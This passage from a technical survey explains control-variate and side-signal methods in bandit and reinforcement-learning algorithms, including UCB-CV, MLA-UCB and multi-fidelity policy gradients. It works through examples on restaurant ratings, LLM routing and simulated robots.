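where w is the signal and β is a fitted weight. Suppose that a customer gives four stars to an order that took 46 minutes, when such orders from that restaurant usually take 36. If each extra minute costs 0.05 stars, the hybrid reward is 4.5, roughly the rating that the customer would have given after a normal wait. A restaurant that is always slow gets no such allowance, because the comparison is with its own usual time.

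If g is right, the hybrid reward has the same mean as the rating and, at the best weight, 1 − ρ² times its variance. The platform can use the hybrid reward in an existing algorithm. The paper uses OFUL, which extends UCB to rewards that are weighted sums of features and gives a larger bonus to combinations of features it has seldom tried. The new version refits β and recomputes all past hybrid rewards every round. It uses ordinary ratings until it has enough data to show, with high confidence, that the hybrid rewards are less noisy.

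All actions share one set of weights, which nearly removes the extra variance from estimating them. Suppose ten restaurants have ten ratings each and the platform records three signals. In UCB-CV, estimating the weights separately multiplies the variance for each restaurant by 1.6. The shared version fits its weights to all 100 orders, which reduces the factor to 98/95, or about 1.03. This relies on the paper's assumption that the correlation is the same for every action. If diners at an expensive restaurant mind waiting less than people ordering a burger, the shared weight is a compromise, which reduces precision but does not by itself cause bias.

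Even with sharing, adding a signal to q existing ones lowers the estimate's variance only if the new signal explains more than 1/(n − q − 2) of the reward variance that the others leave unexplained, where n is the number of orders used to fit the weights. Verma and colleagues suggest adding signals one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the reward, and stopping when the estimate's variance no longer falls.

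The main theorem gives an upper bound on the regret in each round that is √(1 − ρ²) times the original algorithm's bound, apart from constants and a correction that fades with time. It holds for any algorithm whose confidence bounds scale with the noise in the rewards and allow the rewards to be correlated with one another. The second condition is needed because all hybrid rewards share an estimated weight. It excludes UCB1 but admits several algorithms for curved reward functions. Because the theorem compares upper bounds, the actual reduction in regret may be larger or smaller.

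When the platform doesn't know g, it can estimate g from additional delivery times. Let r be the number of signal observations per reward observation. For a single signal, the share of variance that the correction can remove falls from ρ² to ρ²(r − 1)/r. With one extra delivery time for each rated order, r is 2 and the share halves, from 50 to 25 per cent in the paper's default setting, where ρ² is 0.5. With several signals, the platform can collect separate extra samples for each or reuse some of them. As r grows, the variance reduction under both approaches comes close to that for a known g.

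The experiments used three simulated problems, with 50 repetitions of 5,000 rounds each. Two problems used weighted sums of features, and the third used a curved function. Every version with a signal had lower regret than the original algorithm at the default settings. Knowing g exactly worked best, and getting one extra signal per round came second. Two cheaper versions, which used a slightly wrong g or an estimate from a fixed set of past signals, did worse.

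Verma and colleagues also tried five noise levels, which correspond to correlations of about 0.32, 0.45, 0.55, 0.71 and 0.84. Regret fell with each increase in correlation, but this test has the same flaw as the earlier one. The reward's variance at the lowest correlation was seven times that at the highest, and the plot shows only the algorithm that uses the signal.

### Signals that arrive only in some rounds

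A phone may lose its connection, so that the platform has a rating but no delivery time. Verma, Hanawal and Rajkumar (2026), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Limited Control Variates*, adapt UCB-CV to this case. Their algorithm, UCB-LCV, takes a plain average of the n rewards without a signal and a corrected average of the m rewards with one. It then combines the two, giving more weight to the less noisy average. If the best weights are known, the variance relative to a plain average of all m + n rewards is

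(m + n)(1 − ρ²) / (m + n(1 − ρ²))

A rating with a delivery time provides as much information as 1/(1 − ρ²) ratings without one, where ρ is the correlation between ratings and delivery times. At a correlation of 0.8, that is about 2.8 ratings. If 50 of 100 ratings have a delivery time, the platform has the equivalent of 50 + 139 = 189 plain ratings. With 20 delivery times it has the equivalent of 136, and with all 100 it has 278. Each delivery time adds the same amount, so recording them is useful even when some are missing.

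In simulations with ten actions and a signal in half the rounds, UCB-LCV had lower regret than five existing algorithms, including Thompson sampling, which picks actions at random according to how likely each is to be the best. A more informative test varied only how often the signal arrived, from never to always. Regret fell as signals became more frequent. Because the noise in the rewards stayed the same, this test isolates the benefit of the signal, unlike the earlier experiments on correlation. At the correlation of 0.71 used here, the formula predicts the following variances for the frequencies tested.

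| Share of rewards with a signal | Variance relative to no signal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 15% | 87% |
| 45% | 69% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 100% | 50% |

Without side signals, UCB-CV reduces to a method for normally distributed rewards that the paper calls UCB-NORMAL. UCB-NORMAL did better than UCB1-NORMAL, an older algorithm for the same problem, which suggests that part of UCB-CV's original advantage did not come from delivery times or job sizes.

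UCB-LCV has no regret guarantee. It uses the same data to compute the two averages and to estimate how to combine them, and Verma, Hanawal and Rajkumar leave open how to find an exactly unbiased estimate of the resulting variance. The method also assumes that signals go missing at random. If tracking fails mainly in the evening rush, the untracked orders will be slower and rated lower than usual. The plain average then understates the restaurant's quality, and the algorithm lacks the delivery times it would need to correct it.

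### What it takes to know the signal's mean

All three algorithms require the signal's mean for each action. If the platform estimates that mean using only the delivery times of its rated orders, then P equals ω and the correction is zero. Delivery times carry information about individual ratings, but they improve the estimate of the average rating only if the platform knows from another source whether they were unusually long.

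The mean of a side signal is easiest to learn when the action doesn't affect the signal. A job's size is the same whichever server gets it, so the platform can pool its records and use one mean for all servers. Delivery times differ between restaurants, so each restaurant needs its own mean. If the citywide average is 36 minutes and a restaurant always takes 50, using the citywide average would add 0.7 stars to that restaurant's estimated rating because it is slow. The platform most needs to explore new restaurants, but they have no records from which to estimate a mean.

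The usual substitute is an average from N past orders, which the algorithm then treats as exact. With the ideal weight, the variance of the corrected estimate becomes

(1 − ρ²)σ²/n + ρ²σ²/N

which is lower than σ²/n only if N is larger than n. Once a restaurant has more new ratings than old delivery times, the platform would do better to ignore the signal. The second term never shrinks, and the algorithm's confidence bound largely ignores it, so the agent becomes steadily more certain of an estimate that has stopped improving.

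Suppose two restaurants differ by 0.1 stars, the correlation is 0.8, and the platform has 100 past delivery times for each. Errors in the two historical means shift the estimated difference by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.11 stars. The platform then has about a 19 per cent chance of ending up preferring the worse restaurant, however many ratings it collects. Over 100,000 rounds, this mistake can lose 10,000 stars, so the expected loss is up to about 1,900 stars. Ordinary UCB would lose about 920 stars in telling the two restaurants apart, and using the signal would reduce that loss by about 590. With 1,000 past delivery times for each restaurant, the chance of a permanent mistake falls below 1 per cent and the signal is worth using.

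The experiments support this. Verma and Hanawal added an error to the signal's mean, and a large enough error made UCB-CV worse than algorithms without a signal. Verma, Hanawal and Rajkumar found the same for UCB-LCV with errors of up to 0.5, five times the signal's standard deviation. Verma and colleagues tried errors from 0.05 to 1, and separately estimated g from 5 to 20 past signals. With the largest errors or the fewest past signals, their method did worse than the original algorithm.

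These tests probably understate the danger for a platform comparing restaurants. In the UCB-CV experiments, the error was the same for every action, which shifts all the estimates by a similar amount and mostly preserves their order. In the test with short histories, the four actions differed only in the signs of two features, so the agent could choose correctly as long as it knew whether each feature raised or lowered the reward. Errors that differ between restaurants, as in the example above, are more likely to change the ranking.

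It is safer to keep recording delivery times for unrated orders and to update each restaurant's average as they arrive. In the 2023 experiments, updating g with one extra signal per round outperformed both versions that kept g fixed. It takes more computation because every change to g requires recalculating all past hybrid rewards.

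## Predicted rewards from a machine-learning model

A restaurant that has just joined a food-delivery platform has no past delivery times, so UCB-CV, which needs the signal's mean for every action, cannot use delivery times to evaluate it. But the platform can train a model on its records of past customers to predict how a customer will rate an order, then compute a prediction for every past and new customer. Ji and colleagues use such predictions in a bandit algorithm called machine learning-assisted upper confidence bound (MLA-UCB). The predictions may be badly wrong on average, and the algorithm doesn't need the size of that error as an input.

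### A score that is the same for every restaurant

Sometimes a model can predict the reward for each action separately, for example by extrapolating from past settings of a pricing algorithm to new ones. Otherwise it uses only the customer's characteristics and gives every action the same score.

Such a score can show which restaurant was lucky with its customers, though not which restaurant is better. Suppose two new restaurants have 100 ratings each, averaging 4.0 and 4.2 stars. The model predicts an average rating of 4.3 stars from past customers in general, 4.1 from the lower-rated restaurant's customers, and 4.5 from the other's. If ratings rise by half a star for each extra predicted star, the corrected averages are 4.0 + 0.1 and 4.2 − 0.1, or 4.1 for both restaurants. The apparent difference arose because the lower-rated restaurant happened to get harsher critics.

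### From a regression line to a choice

MLA-UCB first tries each action four times to get enough pairs of ratings and predictions for an initial estimate of the noise. After that, like any UCB algorithm, it picks the action with the highest score in every round.

The score starts with the corrected mean. For each action, the algorithm fits a least-squares line to the n ratings as a function of their predictions, then evaluates the line at the average prediction for all n + N customers, current and past. The result is the rating that the line predicts for a typical customer. Ji and colleagues show that it equals the corrected estimate R − λ(P − U) with a fitted weight λ. It is also the intercept of the regression if predictions are measured from their overall average.

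Two things can make this estimate wrong. The average prediction of the n + N customers may differ from the true average, and the line itself may be too high or too low because the ratings scatter around it. The algorithm allows for both by adding the bonus

q × ( s/√(n + N) + r√(Z/n) )

In this formula, s is the standard deviation of the ratings, and r is the standard deviation of their distances from the line. In large samples, r is close to σ√(1 − ρ²). Z is a factor slightly above 1 that grows if the customers who tried this action have unusual predictions. The multiplier q comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The algorithm sets q so that each part of the bonus fails with probability at most 1/(2t√(log t)) in round t, which is about 1 in 5,000 in round 1,000. UCB-CV corresponds to an unlimited N, which removes the first part of the bonus, but it uses a stricter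 limit on the failure probability.

Adding the two parts is cautious because independent errors partly cancel. Using s in the first part is also cautious, because that part should include only the share of the noise that the predictions explain. As a result, it takes far more past predictions to shrink the bonus than to improve the estimate. With 100 ratings, 1,000 past predictions, a correlation of 0.7 and σ = 1, the bracket is 0.030 + 0.071 = 0.101, compared with 0.100 without predictions. The correction has therefore made the estimate more precise without shrinking the bonus. With 10,000 past predictions, the bracket falls to 0.081.

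The table shows how many past predictions the bonus requires if the multiplier is the same with and without predictions. The last two columns give the number of ratings needed for a bonus of a given size, as a percentage of the number needed without predictions.

| Correlation ρ | Past predictions per rating before the bonus shrinks | Ratings needed with 100 past predictions per rating | Ratings needed with unlimited past predictions |
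|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 470 | 111% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 93% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 11 | 66% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 29% | 19% |

### Why the size of the bias doesn't matter

Old data can be much less useful when no current data corresponds to it. In *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, Cheung and Lyu (2024) consider an agent that starts with old rewards for each action, possibly drawn from a different distribution than the new ones. Their example is a company that is launching a product in Singapore and has sales data from the United States. They prove that, without some limit on the difference between the old and new distributions, no policy can both outperform ordinary UCB when the old data is accurate and match it when the old data is inaccurate.

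To see why, suppose old ratings favour a burger bar over a noodle shop by a small margin. The old ratings are still right in Leeds, but in York the noodle shop is now slightly better. A policy that uses the old ratings to reduce its regret in Leeds does so by seldom trying the noodle shop. It starts with the same ratings in York, so it seldom tries the noodle shop there either and collects too few new ratings to distinguish York from Leeds. If the gap between the two restaurants in Leeds is T^(−β), for some β below ½, the regret in York grows at least as fast as T^(1−β), which is worse than √T. Even unlimited old ratings wouldn't help, because they are the same in both cities.

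Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, therefore requires the designer to set an upper limit V on the gap between the old and new means. For each action, it computes an ordinary UCB score and a score that pools old and new rewards, then uses the lower one. The pooled score's bonus includes an extra allowance of V times the share of old rewards in the pool. Suppose an action has 100 new ratings and 1,000 old ones in round 10,000. With the standard UCB bonus and σ = 1, the ordinary score includes a bonus of 0.43. The pooled bonus is 0.22 if V is 0.1, so the old ratings help. If V is 0.5, the pooled bonus rises to 0.58, and the agent will usually ignore the old ratings.

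MLA-UCB doesn't need such a limit because the platform makes the same kind of prediction for current customers, whose actual ratings it has. If the model overestimates ratings by two stars, P and U are both two stars too high, and the error cancels in P − U. Old ratings from another city have no equivalent of P, so the agent can't separate their bias from a real difference between restaurants.

### The largest possible saving

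For normally distributed rewards and predictions, Ji and colleagues prove that the expected regret of MLA-UCB over T rounds is at most the sum, over all poor actions, of

2Δ log T / log(1 + Δ²/(σ²(1 − ρ²)))

plus a term that grows as (log T)^(5/6). Without predictions, the best possible leading term has the same form with ρ = 0. The predictions therefore act as if they had reduced the variance of the rewards from σ² to σ²(1 − ρ²).

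For an action with a gap of 0.2 and σ = 1, the leading term without predictions is 0.4 log T / log 1.04, or about 10.2 log T. Predictions with a correlation of 0.7 raise Δ²/(σ²(1 − ρ²)) from 0.04 to 0.04/0.51 = 0.078, which lowers the term to about 5.3 log T. Over 10,000 rounds, this means trying the action about 244 times instead of 470 and losing 49 units of reward instead of 94. This 48 per cent reduction is close to ρ² = 0.49. The reduction is smaller for actions that are easy to rule out without predictions, and with a gap of 1, the same correlation reduces the term by 36 per cent.

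In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, Ji and colleagues claimed that predictions lower the regret. In the April 2026 revision, they also prove that no uniformly good policy can lower it further in the long run. A policy is uniformly good if its regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T, whatever the true means, predicted means and correlations are. This condition excludes policies such as always choosing the same restaurant, which has no regret if that restaurant happens to be the best.

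The proof compares the real situation with an imaginary one in which a poor restaurant is slightly better than the current best and its ratings are somewhat more variable, but all predictions have the same distribution. A uniformly good policy would have to order from this restaurant most of the time in the imaginary situation, so in the real one it must gather enough evidence to rule the imaginary one out. Because predictions have the same distribution in both situations, past predictions provide no such evidence, however many there are, and the policy needs ratings. Each rating, together with its prediction, provides on average ½ log(1 + Δ²/(σ²(1 − ρ²))) units of evidence. The policy needs about log T units, so dividing log T by this average gives the number of times it must try the restaurant.

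MLA-UCB reaches this limit if the number of past predictions per action grows at least as fast as (log T)^(4/3), but the constants are large. In the example with a gap of 0.2, 10,000 rounds and a correlation of 0.7, the paper's more detailed theorem guarantees a lower leading term only with about 135,000 past predictions for the action. By the table's rule, about 2,700 past predictions are enough to shrink the bonus with 244 ratings. The remaining term also fades slowly relative to the leading term. At 10,000 rounds, (log T)^(5/6) is 6.4 and log T is 9.2.

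The limit applies to policies that must work whatever the bias in the predictions. A designer who assumes something about the bias may do better. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that sends each query to one of several language models. The system receives the true reward of the model that answered and predicted rewards for related models that it didn't call. It subtracts an estimate of each model's prediction bias, then learns from the corrected predictions as if they were true rewards. With four predictions per round, the part of the regret bound that comes from exploration falls by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

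This relies on the predictor's error being constant for each model, apart from bounded noise. If it overrates a model on programming questions and underrates it on history questions, subtracting a constant does not remove both errors. The regret bound also grows with the noise in the predictions. Sridhar and colleagues therefore offer a second algorithm, which runs an ordinary bandit alongside the one that uses predictions and gives more weight to whichever does better. Its guarantee is close to the better of their two guarantees.

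### Ratings in batches

Star ratings and right-or-wrong answers aren't normally distributed, so the exact t-distribution no longer applies. Many standard alternatives require a known range for the data. Ratings run from one to five stars, but how far they can fall from the regression line is unknown.

Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by having the agent apply each choice to a batch of m customers, as an online shop might if it can change its prices only once a day. The average of a large batch is approximately normally distributed. The proof uses a theorem that bounds the relative error of this approximation in the tail, because the algorithm relies on events with a probability of about 1 in t, and the ordinary central limit theorem isn't precise enough that far out.

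The algorithm fits the regression to all individual customers, as before. It replaces the t multiplier with √(2 log t) and enlarges the bonus by a factor of 1 + m^(−1/3), which is about 1.22 for batches of 100. The leading term of the regret again contains the variance σ²(1 − ρ²). However, the proof requires batches of at least 8(log T)⁴ customers, or about 18,000 for an experiment of 1,000 rounds. It also assumes that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution and that the gaps between actions are too small for the first batch to identify the best one.

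### Simulations and two applied studies

In the paper's simplest simulation, one of five actions was better than the other four but had the lowest mean prediction, so an agent that substituted predictions for rewards would have chosen a worse action. Over 1,000 rounds, the regret of MLA-UCB fell roughly linearly as ρ² increased. About 1,000 past predictions per action were enough to bring the regret close to its limit.

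With 500 or more past predictions, MLA-UCB did better than the baseline whenever ρ² was above 0.1. The predictions are unlikely to explain all of this advantage, because at ρ² = 0.1 they don't shrink the bonus until there are about 380 of them for each rating. The baseline, an established algorithm for normal rewards with unknown variance, also uses an approximate multiplier that is larger than necessary. With 100 ratings in round 1,000, its bonus is about 3.9 standard errors, while MLA-UCB's exact multiplier is about 3.7. That difference alone lets MLA-UCB reach the same bonus with about a tenth fewer ratings.

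Ji and colleagues also tested predictions from real models. The reward was a sine function of two squared user features, which a linear model cannot fit, plus noise. Without noise, the average ρ² was 0.85 for a decision tree, 0.68 for a neural network and 0.002 for linear regression. With the most noise, it fell to 0.16 for the tree and 0.28 for the network. Better predictions generally reduced regret more, and with linear regression the algorithm did about as well as the baseline.

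The batched simulations are a cleaner test because both algorithms used the same multiplier. Predictions from the tree and the network again reduced regret, most when the gap between actions was about 1/√m, or 0.1 for batches of 100. These batches were far smaller than the proof requires, so the method seems to work even where its guarantee does not apply.

One of the two applied studies concerns a business that wants to find the most accurate commercial language model for its questions. The actions were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 exam and textbook questions in 14 subjects. The reward was the share of a batch of questions that the chosen model answered correctly. The side signal was the share answered correctly by Llama 3.1 70B, which a business can run on its own computers without paying for each query.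 Llama's result is the same whichever commercial model gets the batch, so it can't be used to rank them, but it indicates how hard the questions were. The average ρ² was 0.146, and Ji and colleagues report that regret fell in proportion, which would be a reduction of about 15 per cent.

The other study used records from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The actions were 20 videos, and the reward was the time a user spent watching a video divided by its length. The researchers trained a model on the remaining videos, using 30 features of the users and 56 of the videos, and computed past predictions for a group of users kept out of the experiment. The average ρ² was only 0.073, and they again report a proportional reduction in regret, of about 7 per cent.

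The predictions may not have produced all of this saving. At this correlation, the bonus shrinks only once a video has about 730 past predictions for each rating. The dataset has nearly complete records for 1,411 users. If the held-out users came from that group, there were too few of them to shrink the bonus of any video with more than one rating. The exact multiplier may account for much of the gain, and less noisy estimates for some of it. Running MLA-UCB with random numbers in place of the predictions would help separate these effects.

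### When past users differ from current ones

Like other forms of correction, MLA-UCB assumes that past and current customers come from the same distribution. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption becomes less plausible as the pool of past customers grows, since a larger pool usually reaches further back in time. Neither applied study tests the assumption, because each drew its past and current cases from a single dataset.

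Suppose that past customers have a mean prediction s above that of current customers. U is then too high by s, and the corrected estimate R − λ(P − U) is too high by

λs = (ρσ/τ) × N/(n + N) × s

where τ is the standard deviation of the predictions. With a correlation of 0.7, σ = τ = 1 and a large pool, a shift of 0.3 moves the estimate by 0.21. This is more than the gap of 0.2 in the earlier example. A shift of only 0.065 does as much harm as chance does after 244 ratings, and the algorithm's bonus makes no allowance for it.

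An error changes the ranking of two actions only if it raises the worse one, relative to the better one, by more than the gap between their true means, that is, if λₖsₖ − λ*s* > Δ, where k is the worse action and * the better one. The table applies this condition to two restaurants whose true means differ by 0.2.

| Predictions | Weight (better, worse) | Shift (better, worse) | Error (better, worse) | Estimated gap |
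|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for both, equal weights | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Same score for both, unequal weights | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.15, 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Separate score for each | 0.7, 0.7 | −0.2, 0.1 | −0.14, 0.07 | −0.01 |

A model that gives every restaurant the same score is therefore safer in this respect than one that scores them separately, because the shift is the same for all restaurants and does no harm if their weights are similar. The last row could arise if the share of students among customers doubled from 20 to 40 per cent, and the model gave students one star more than other customers for a burger bar and half a star less for an expensive restaurant. Shifts of a fifth of a star or less are then enough to hide that the burger bar is better.

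Equal correlations don't guarantee equal weights, because the weight contains the factor N/(n + N), which falls as an action collects ratings. Suppose each restaurant has 1,000 past predictions, the slope is 0.7 and the shift is 0.5. After many thousands of orders, the better restaurant's estimate has almost no error. The worse restaurant's estimate starts with an error of nearly 0.35, which makes that restaurant look like the better one until it has about 750 ratings, three times as many as it should need. Unlike an error in UCB-CV's fixed mean, this error shrinks with every extra order.

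The platform can check for a shift without any ratings by comparing the average prediction for past and current customers. If the averages differ, it can drop the older records, which leaves a smaller pool. It can also give more weight to past customers who resemble current ones. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that existing prediction-powered estimators lack a general, well-founded way to handle such shifts, and proposes versions that handle them.

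Often the platform wouldn't need past customers. A prediction based on customer characteristics doesn't depend on where the customer orders, so the platform can compute every restaurant's prediction for every current customer. In an experiment with 10,000 orders, a restaurant with 244 of them has a pool of 9,756 other customers from the same period, or 40 predictions per rating. That is well above the 11 needed at a correlation of 0.7. The proofs for MLA-UCB assume a pool collected in advance, so they would need adapting. If customers change during the experiment, a restaurant that the agent tried mainly in the first week would still have an unrepresentative sample.

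## A cheap simulator beside a costly environment

When actions change what happens next, a single reward is a poor measure of how good an action was. Suppose the food-delivery platform starts using robots. A robot makes hundreds of steering decisions on each trip, and a swerve that does no harm at first can leave it stuck behind a bin a minute later. The agent therefore evaluates a policy by its return, the sum of the rewards over a whole episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The platform has to send a robot on a real trip to observe one return.

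The side signal is the return that the same policy earns in a simulator. Engineers call this simulator the low-fidelity environment, and they call the real world, or a very accurate simulation of it, the high-fidelity environment. Unlike archived delivery times, simulated returns need not go out of date, because the designer can run each new policy in the simulator as soon as the agent adopts it.

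Suppose that 20 real trips have an average return of 60, simulated copies of those trips average 70, and 2,000 further simulated trips average 74. The copies did 4 points worse than simulated trips usually do, so the real trips were probably unlucky too. With a weight of 0.8, the corrected estimate is 60 + 0.8 × (74 − 70) = 63.2. The simulator overestimates returns by about ten points, but this error cancels in the subtraction, like the bias in the predictions that MLA-UCB uses.

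### Making a simulated copy of a real episode

If the designer simply runs the policy once in each environment, the two returns are uncorrelated, even if the simulator is perfect. A copy has to share some of the real episode's luck. Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, share the starting state and the randomness in the policy's own choices. Their policies choose an action by computing

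action = m(s) + d(s) × ω

where m(s) and d(s) are a mean and a standard deviation that depend on the state s, and ω is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The algorithm draws a sequence of ω values, uses it for the real episode, resets the simulator to the real starting state, and uses the same sequence again. A similar method works when the agent chooses from a list of options.

The two robots share the same draws but may take different actions. At first, both are in the same place and steer the same way. If the real pavement is slippery, the real robot soon drifts towards the kerb, where its policy has a different mean, so the same draw produces a different action. The two episodes then have less and less in common.

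To see roughly how quickly this matters, suppose that the correlation between real and simulated rewards starts at 1 and falls by 1 per cent with each step, and that rewards at different steps are independent and equally variable. The correlation between the real and simulated returns is then 0.96 over 10 steps, 0.63 over 100 and 0.10 over 1,000. The share of the noise that the simulator can remove falls correspondingly from 91 to 40 to 1 per cent. Discounting slows this decay because it weights early steps more heavily. With γ = 0.99, the correlation over 1,000 steps is 0.67.

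Liu and colleagues tested shared draws on a simulated one-legged robot. Sharing them clearly sped up learning when friction in the target environment was 1.2 times that in the cheap simulator. It made much less difference when friction was half that in the simulator, because the two episodes diverged despite the shared draws.

The designer doesn't control random events such as gusts of wind or passing pedestrians, so the simulator has to sample its own. If such events account for half the variance of the return, even a perfect simulator's returns have a correlation of only 0.5 with the real ones, and the correction removes at most a quarter of the variance.

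The method also needs a simulator that can be reset to any real starting state. Liu and colleagues left out a standard four-legged robot because its state includes contact forces they couldn't reset reliably. A follow-up, *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still assumes the simulator can be reset to recorded states.

Moving the simulated robot back to the real robot's position every few steps keeps the episodes together. Liu and colleagues found that this sped up early learning at 1.2 times the friction but hurt learning later in training at half the friction. The correction requires the copies and the further simulated trips to have the same expected return. Copies that are repeatedly moved back to the real path no longer follow the simulator's own dynamics, so their expected return can differ, and the correction then adds a bias.

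### Correcting the value of each action

An earlier method keeps the two episodes together at every step. *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Khairy and Balaprakash, 2022) separately estimates the value of each state-action pair, which is the expected return from taking the action in that state and then following the policy. Its algorithm repeats four steps.

1. The agent completes a real episode.
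2. It computes the rewards that the simulator would have given for the same states and actions.
3. From each of those states and actions, it runs further episodes in the simulator to estimate the mean simulated return.
4. It corrects the average real return for each state and action, then updates its policy to take the action with the highest corrected value 90 per cent of the time and a random action otherwise.

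Khairy and Balaprakash derive the usual reduction in variance, to 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real returns. They also show how this helps the agent choose between actions. Suppose two actions differ in value by 0.2, returns have a standard deviation of 1, and the agent has 100 real episodes for each action. Their bound guarantees at least a 67 per cent chance of picking the better action without the simulator, and at least 85 per cent with a simulator whose correlation is 0.8.

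The paper describes the estimate as unbiased, but it seems to be unbiased only if the simulator moves between states as the real environment does. The copies in step 2 follow real paths, while the episodes in step 3 follow simulated ones. If the simulated robot never slips on wet leaves, the simulator's rewards might average 66 along real paths and 74 along its own. The algorithm treats the 8-point shortfall as bad luck on the real trips and, with a weight of 0.8, adds 6.4 points to the estimate. More real trips don't remove this error, and it can change the agent's choice between two routes if only one has leaves on it.

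The first experiments used randomly generated problems, including one with 200 states and eight actions. Each simulator was a copy of the problem with noise added to the true rewards and transition probabilities. Over 10,000 real episodes, the agent learnt better policies with a simulator than without one, and more simulated episodes improved them further. The advantage disappeared when the noise was ten times as strong as the signal. At that level, simulated rewards were wrong by 1.03 on average, although true rewards ranged from 0 to 1.

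In the second test, the agent searched for a good image-recognition network among 15,625 designs, changing one part of a design at a time. Its reward was the new network's accuracy after 200 passes through the training data, and the side signal was the accuracy after ten passes. The two environments had the same transitions and differed only in their rewards, so the estimate was unbiased, and the agent did better than one without the signal. In a second version, the environment that supplied the side signal left out one of the six parts of the network, and the gain was smaller.

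Khairy and Balaprakash count only the costly episodes, but the cheap ones can add up. A costly episode in this search tries about seven networks, or 1,400 passes in total. For each of the seven, the agent runs five cheap episodes, which also try about seven networks each. That makes 245 networks and 2,450 passes, so the cheap signal would take more computing than the true reward if the agent had to train every network afresh. (In the experiment, it looked up the results in a published table.)

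### Dividing a budget

Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2016), in *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation*, work out how to divide a fixed budget between a costly model and any number of cheap ones. With one simulator, let n be the number of real runs, M the total number of simulated runs, including the n copies, and w the cost of a simulated run relative to a real one. The budget is then n + wM. The variance at the best weight is the one derived for restaurant ratings, σ²[(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M], and it is smallest when

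M/n = √( ρ² / (w(1 − ρ²)) )

A more accurate or cheaper simulator therefore deserves more runs, but only in proportion to the square root of 1/w. If simulation becomes 100 times cheaper, the designer should run ten times as many simulations per real run and spend a smaller share of the budget on them. Compared with spending everything on real runs, the variance is multiplied by

(√(1 − ρ²) + √(wρ²))²

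The table uses these formulas. At a correlation of 0.1 and w = 0.1, the formula gives fewer simulated runs than real ones, so that entry uses one simulated copy per real run instead.

| Correlation ρ | Simulated runs per real run, w = 0.01 | Variance at equal cost, w = 0.01 | Variance at equal cost, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 101% | 110% |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 97% | 110% |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 84% | 105% |
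| 0.8 | 13.3 | 46% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 20.6 | 28% | 52% |

With a budget equal to the cost of 1,000 real runs, a correlation ρ of 0.8, and simulated runs that each cost a hundredth as much as a real one (w = 0.01), the best plan is 882 real runs and about 11,800 simulated ones. This gives an estimate as precise as 2,163 real runs would. The simulator improves precision on a fixed budget only if ρ exceeds 2√w/(1 + w), which is about 0.2 for w = 0.01 and 0.57 for w = 0.1. The designer has to estimate ρ from some paired runs before applying this rule.

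Peherstorfer and colleagues report cutting computing time by up to four orders of magnitude on two engineering problems, a damaged plate that bends under load and a chemical reactor. Savings that large require a correlation above 0.99995 between the two models. Deterministic models that receive exactly the same inputs can be that closely correlated, but a simulator and a robot on a windy street won't be.

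### Correcting the policy gradient

A separate estimate for every state and action is impossible for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Liu and colleagues instead correct the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to raise the expected return fastest. They start from REINFORCE, an algorithm that computes for each episode

X = (1/T) Σₜ Gₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where T is the number of steps, Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, and π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took. Following the gradient of X makes actions that preceded high returns more likely. The average of this gradient over many episodes points in the right direction, but with few episodes it is very noisy.

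Their method, multi-fidelity policy gradients or MFPG, replaces X with

Z = X(real) + c(X(copy) − μ)

Here μ is the average of X over many further simulated episodes, and the best c is −ρσ/τ, where σ and τ are the standard deviations of X in the real and simulated episodes. The copies now follow the simulator's own dynamics from the real starting state, so X(copy) and μ have the same expected value and the correction is unbiased for any c fixed in advance. In practice, the algorithm estimates c partly from the current episodes, which can introduce a small bias. It steadies the estimate by averaging over earlier updates. (The same kind of correction works for language models, with an AI judge's labels in place of the simulator.)

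Liu and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions and with suitably shrinking steps, the policy converges to a local optimum in the real environment, however inaccurate the simulator is. Their bound on the convergence rate has one term for the distance between the starting policy and the best one, and another for noise. Using the simulator multiplies only the noise term by 1 − ρ². The proof applies this factor to the gradient of X as well as to X itself, although the real and simulated gradients may be less closely correlated than the two values of X.

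### Robots with altered gravity and friction

The experiments used three standard simulated robots: Hopper, which has one leg; Walker2d, which has two; and HalfCheetah, a flat, two-legged runner. The ordinary version of each served as the cheap simulator, and a version with altered gravity or friction stood in for the costly real environment. Each update used 100 steps from the costly environment and up to 100 times as many from the simulator. Training ran for up to a million steps in the costly environment, with 20 repetitions per setting.

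Liu and colleagues compared MFPG with training on data from the environment alone, training on data from the simulator alone, and two methods that adjust the simulator's rewards. DARC trains classifiers to tell simulated movements from real ones and penalises simulated movements that look unrealistic. PAR learns to predict real movements and penalises simulated ones that differ from its predictions.

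For Hopper with altered gravity and Walker2d with altered friction, MFPG did significantly better than training on the costly data alone in all eight settings between half and double the normal level. None of the other methods did so consistently. At five times the normal level, the correlation fell close to zero in Hopper, and MFPG's benefit disappeared for both robots.

Simulated data mostly hurt performance on HalfCheetah. When friction was between half and double its normal level, DARC and training in the simulator alone did significantly worse than using only data from the costly environment, and MFPG did about as well. PAR did best, but it needed separate tuning for each robot. At five times the normal friction, PAR, DARC and training in the simulator alone all failed, and MFPG became unstable late in training, perhaps because of errors in the estimated weight.

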